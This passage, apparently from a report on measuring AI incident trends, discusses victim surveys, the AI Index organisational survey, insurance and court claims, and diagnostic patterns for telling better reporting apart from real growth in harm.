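A population survey can measure both harm and reporting. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether they suffered a particular harm in the past year and, if so, whether they told the police, a company or anyone else. More harm raises the share of respondents who are victims, and better reporting raises the share of victims who told someone. Mengesha and colleagues consider such surveys necessary for harms that are too private to report.

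A small change in the share of victims who complain can have a large effect on official figures. The estimate that 4.8% of fraud victims complain comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, before generative AI was in wide use. If the share rose to 7.3%, complaints would increase by 52% with no increase in victims, matching the growth in investment fraud complaints to the FBI from 2024 to 2025. Detecting that change would take about 1,000 victims in each survey. If one adult in 20 had been a victim, researchers would have to question 20,000 people each time.

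Victims of a cloned voice may not know that AI was involved, so a survey gets more reliable answers by asking about the fraud itself than by asking about "AI fraud". Mistaken answers also distort the results when a harm is rare. Suppose 1% of people are victims and another 1% wrongly think they are, so the measured rate is 2%. If the number of real victims doubles and the number of mistaken answers stays the same, the measured rate rises to 3%, an increase of only 50%.

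For organisations, a repeated survey already exists. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations had experienced at least one in each year. Among those affected, the numbers changed:

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
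| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The average number of incidents per affected organisation hardly changed, although Stanford HAI describes this as an increase in the number of incidents. Using the midpoint of each range and counting "10 or more" as ten, the average was 4.1 in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025. The rise from 30% to 50% mostly reflects fewer organisations with one or two incidents, but fewer also had ten or more. Chance may have contributed too, because if 500 organisations answered each year, only about 40 would have had incidents, and a 20-point shift in a group that small would be close to what chance could produce.

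The share of organisations that said they had experienced an incident held steady at 8% while the AIID count grew by 55%, which might suggest that the growth came from better reporting. But the survey left out China and did not ask members of the public, who are the victims of many deepfake scams. Another 3% to 5% of organisations did not know whether they had experienced an incident, which is a large share compared with the 8%.

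Better record-keeping could have raised the survey's numbers as well. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, so more of them may have been keeping track of incidents. But the share that said such policies had reduced their incidents rose from 17% to 25%. The survey is useful mainly because its questions are similar each year, and more years of data would make a trend easier to see.

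### Insurance and court claims

People file insurance claims to recover money, so claims depend less on whether a journalist finds the case interesting. The number of claims per policy should rise if harm per customer is growing and stay level if only press coverage is growing.

Claims can reveal harm that other sources miss. The Norwegian compensation and insurance records contained 32 deaths that were missing from both main registers. But the national insurance register covered only about 80% of the market, and 50% to 60% in high-risk industries. If more insurers had joined, recorded deaths would have risen without any change in safety. AI claims would also rise as more companies bought cover, so interpreting the increase requires knowing the number of policies.

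Court cases are harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues examined wrongful arrests in the United States that followed mistaken face matches. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, documented two cases each year from 2022 to 2024, although police searches on one commercial system doubled between 2023 and 2024. The AIID has six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but some of the 2024 entries cover several people, so the estimated number of arrests rose from six to between 15 and 71. Both sources depend on lawsuits and press coverage, and Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the trend was unclassifiable.

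Claims can also arrive years after the harm, and many settlements are confidential. One successful lawsuit may encourage earlier victims to sue, producing a wave of claims about old events. Sorting claims by the date of the harm would show whether a rise in claims came from old events.

### Patterns and the explanations they favour

No single pattern is conclusive, because each can have another cause:

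| Pattern | Favours | Could also come from |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cases multiply while severe cases, nearly all of them recorded, stay level | Better reporting | Growth in minor harm only |
| Severe and minor cases grow at the same pace | More harm | Better reporting of both |
| New entries increase, but counts by event date stay level after correction for delay | Late entry of old cases | Longer delays than the correction assumes |
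| The database grows, but a fixed search finds no more cases | Harder searching by editors | Outdated search terms |
| Two lists grow and their overlap grows faster | Better reporting | Lists that increasingly copy the same sources |
| Two lists and their overlap grow at the same pace | More harm | More news coverage of the same amount of harm |
| Complaints outpace use, but the harmful share of audited logs stays level | Better reporting | Harm that the logs don't show |
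| The share of people harmed stays level, but more victims complain | Better reporting | Victims who don't realise they were harmed |
| Claims per policy rise, and so does the harmful share of audited logs | More harm per use | Publicity about claims in the same year that auditors became stricter |

Agreement between two tests is most useful when they have different weaknesses. Press attention can raise both the count from a fixed news search and an overlap estimate from news-based lists, but it should not affect a blind audit of randomly selected logs.

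### Who holds the data

Anyone can already use the AIID and AIM, crash reports for self-driving cars, the FBI's yearly complaint totals and the AI Index survey. These are enough for fixed searches, corrections for reporting delay and rough severity tests. The remaining tests mostly need data that companies and governments hold.

Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers can collect full incident data on their own systems. OpenAI has released some estimates from its logs, but as of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for suicidal conversations with Gemini. National authorities receive the serious-incident reports required by the EU's AI Act. Mengesha and colleagues think government authorities may already have enough data on breaches at financial firms to identify a trend that outsiders can't. Insurers have claims records, and the parties to a confidential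 settlement know its terms.

Abraham and colleagues propose checking public trends against companies' internal incident records, claims settlements and audit results. This need not expose private conversations. A large chatbot provider could audit a random sample of conversations every year, using the same instructions each time, and publish how many it reviewed, how many were harmful, and how many of the harmful ones had led to a complaint.
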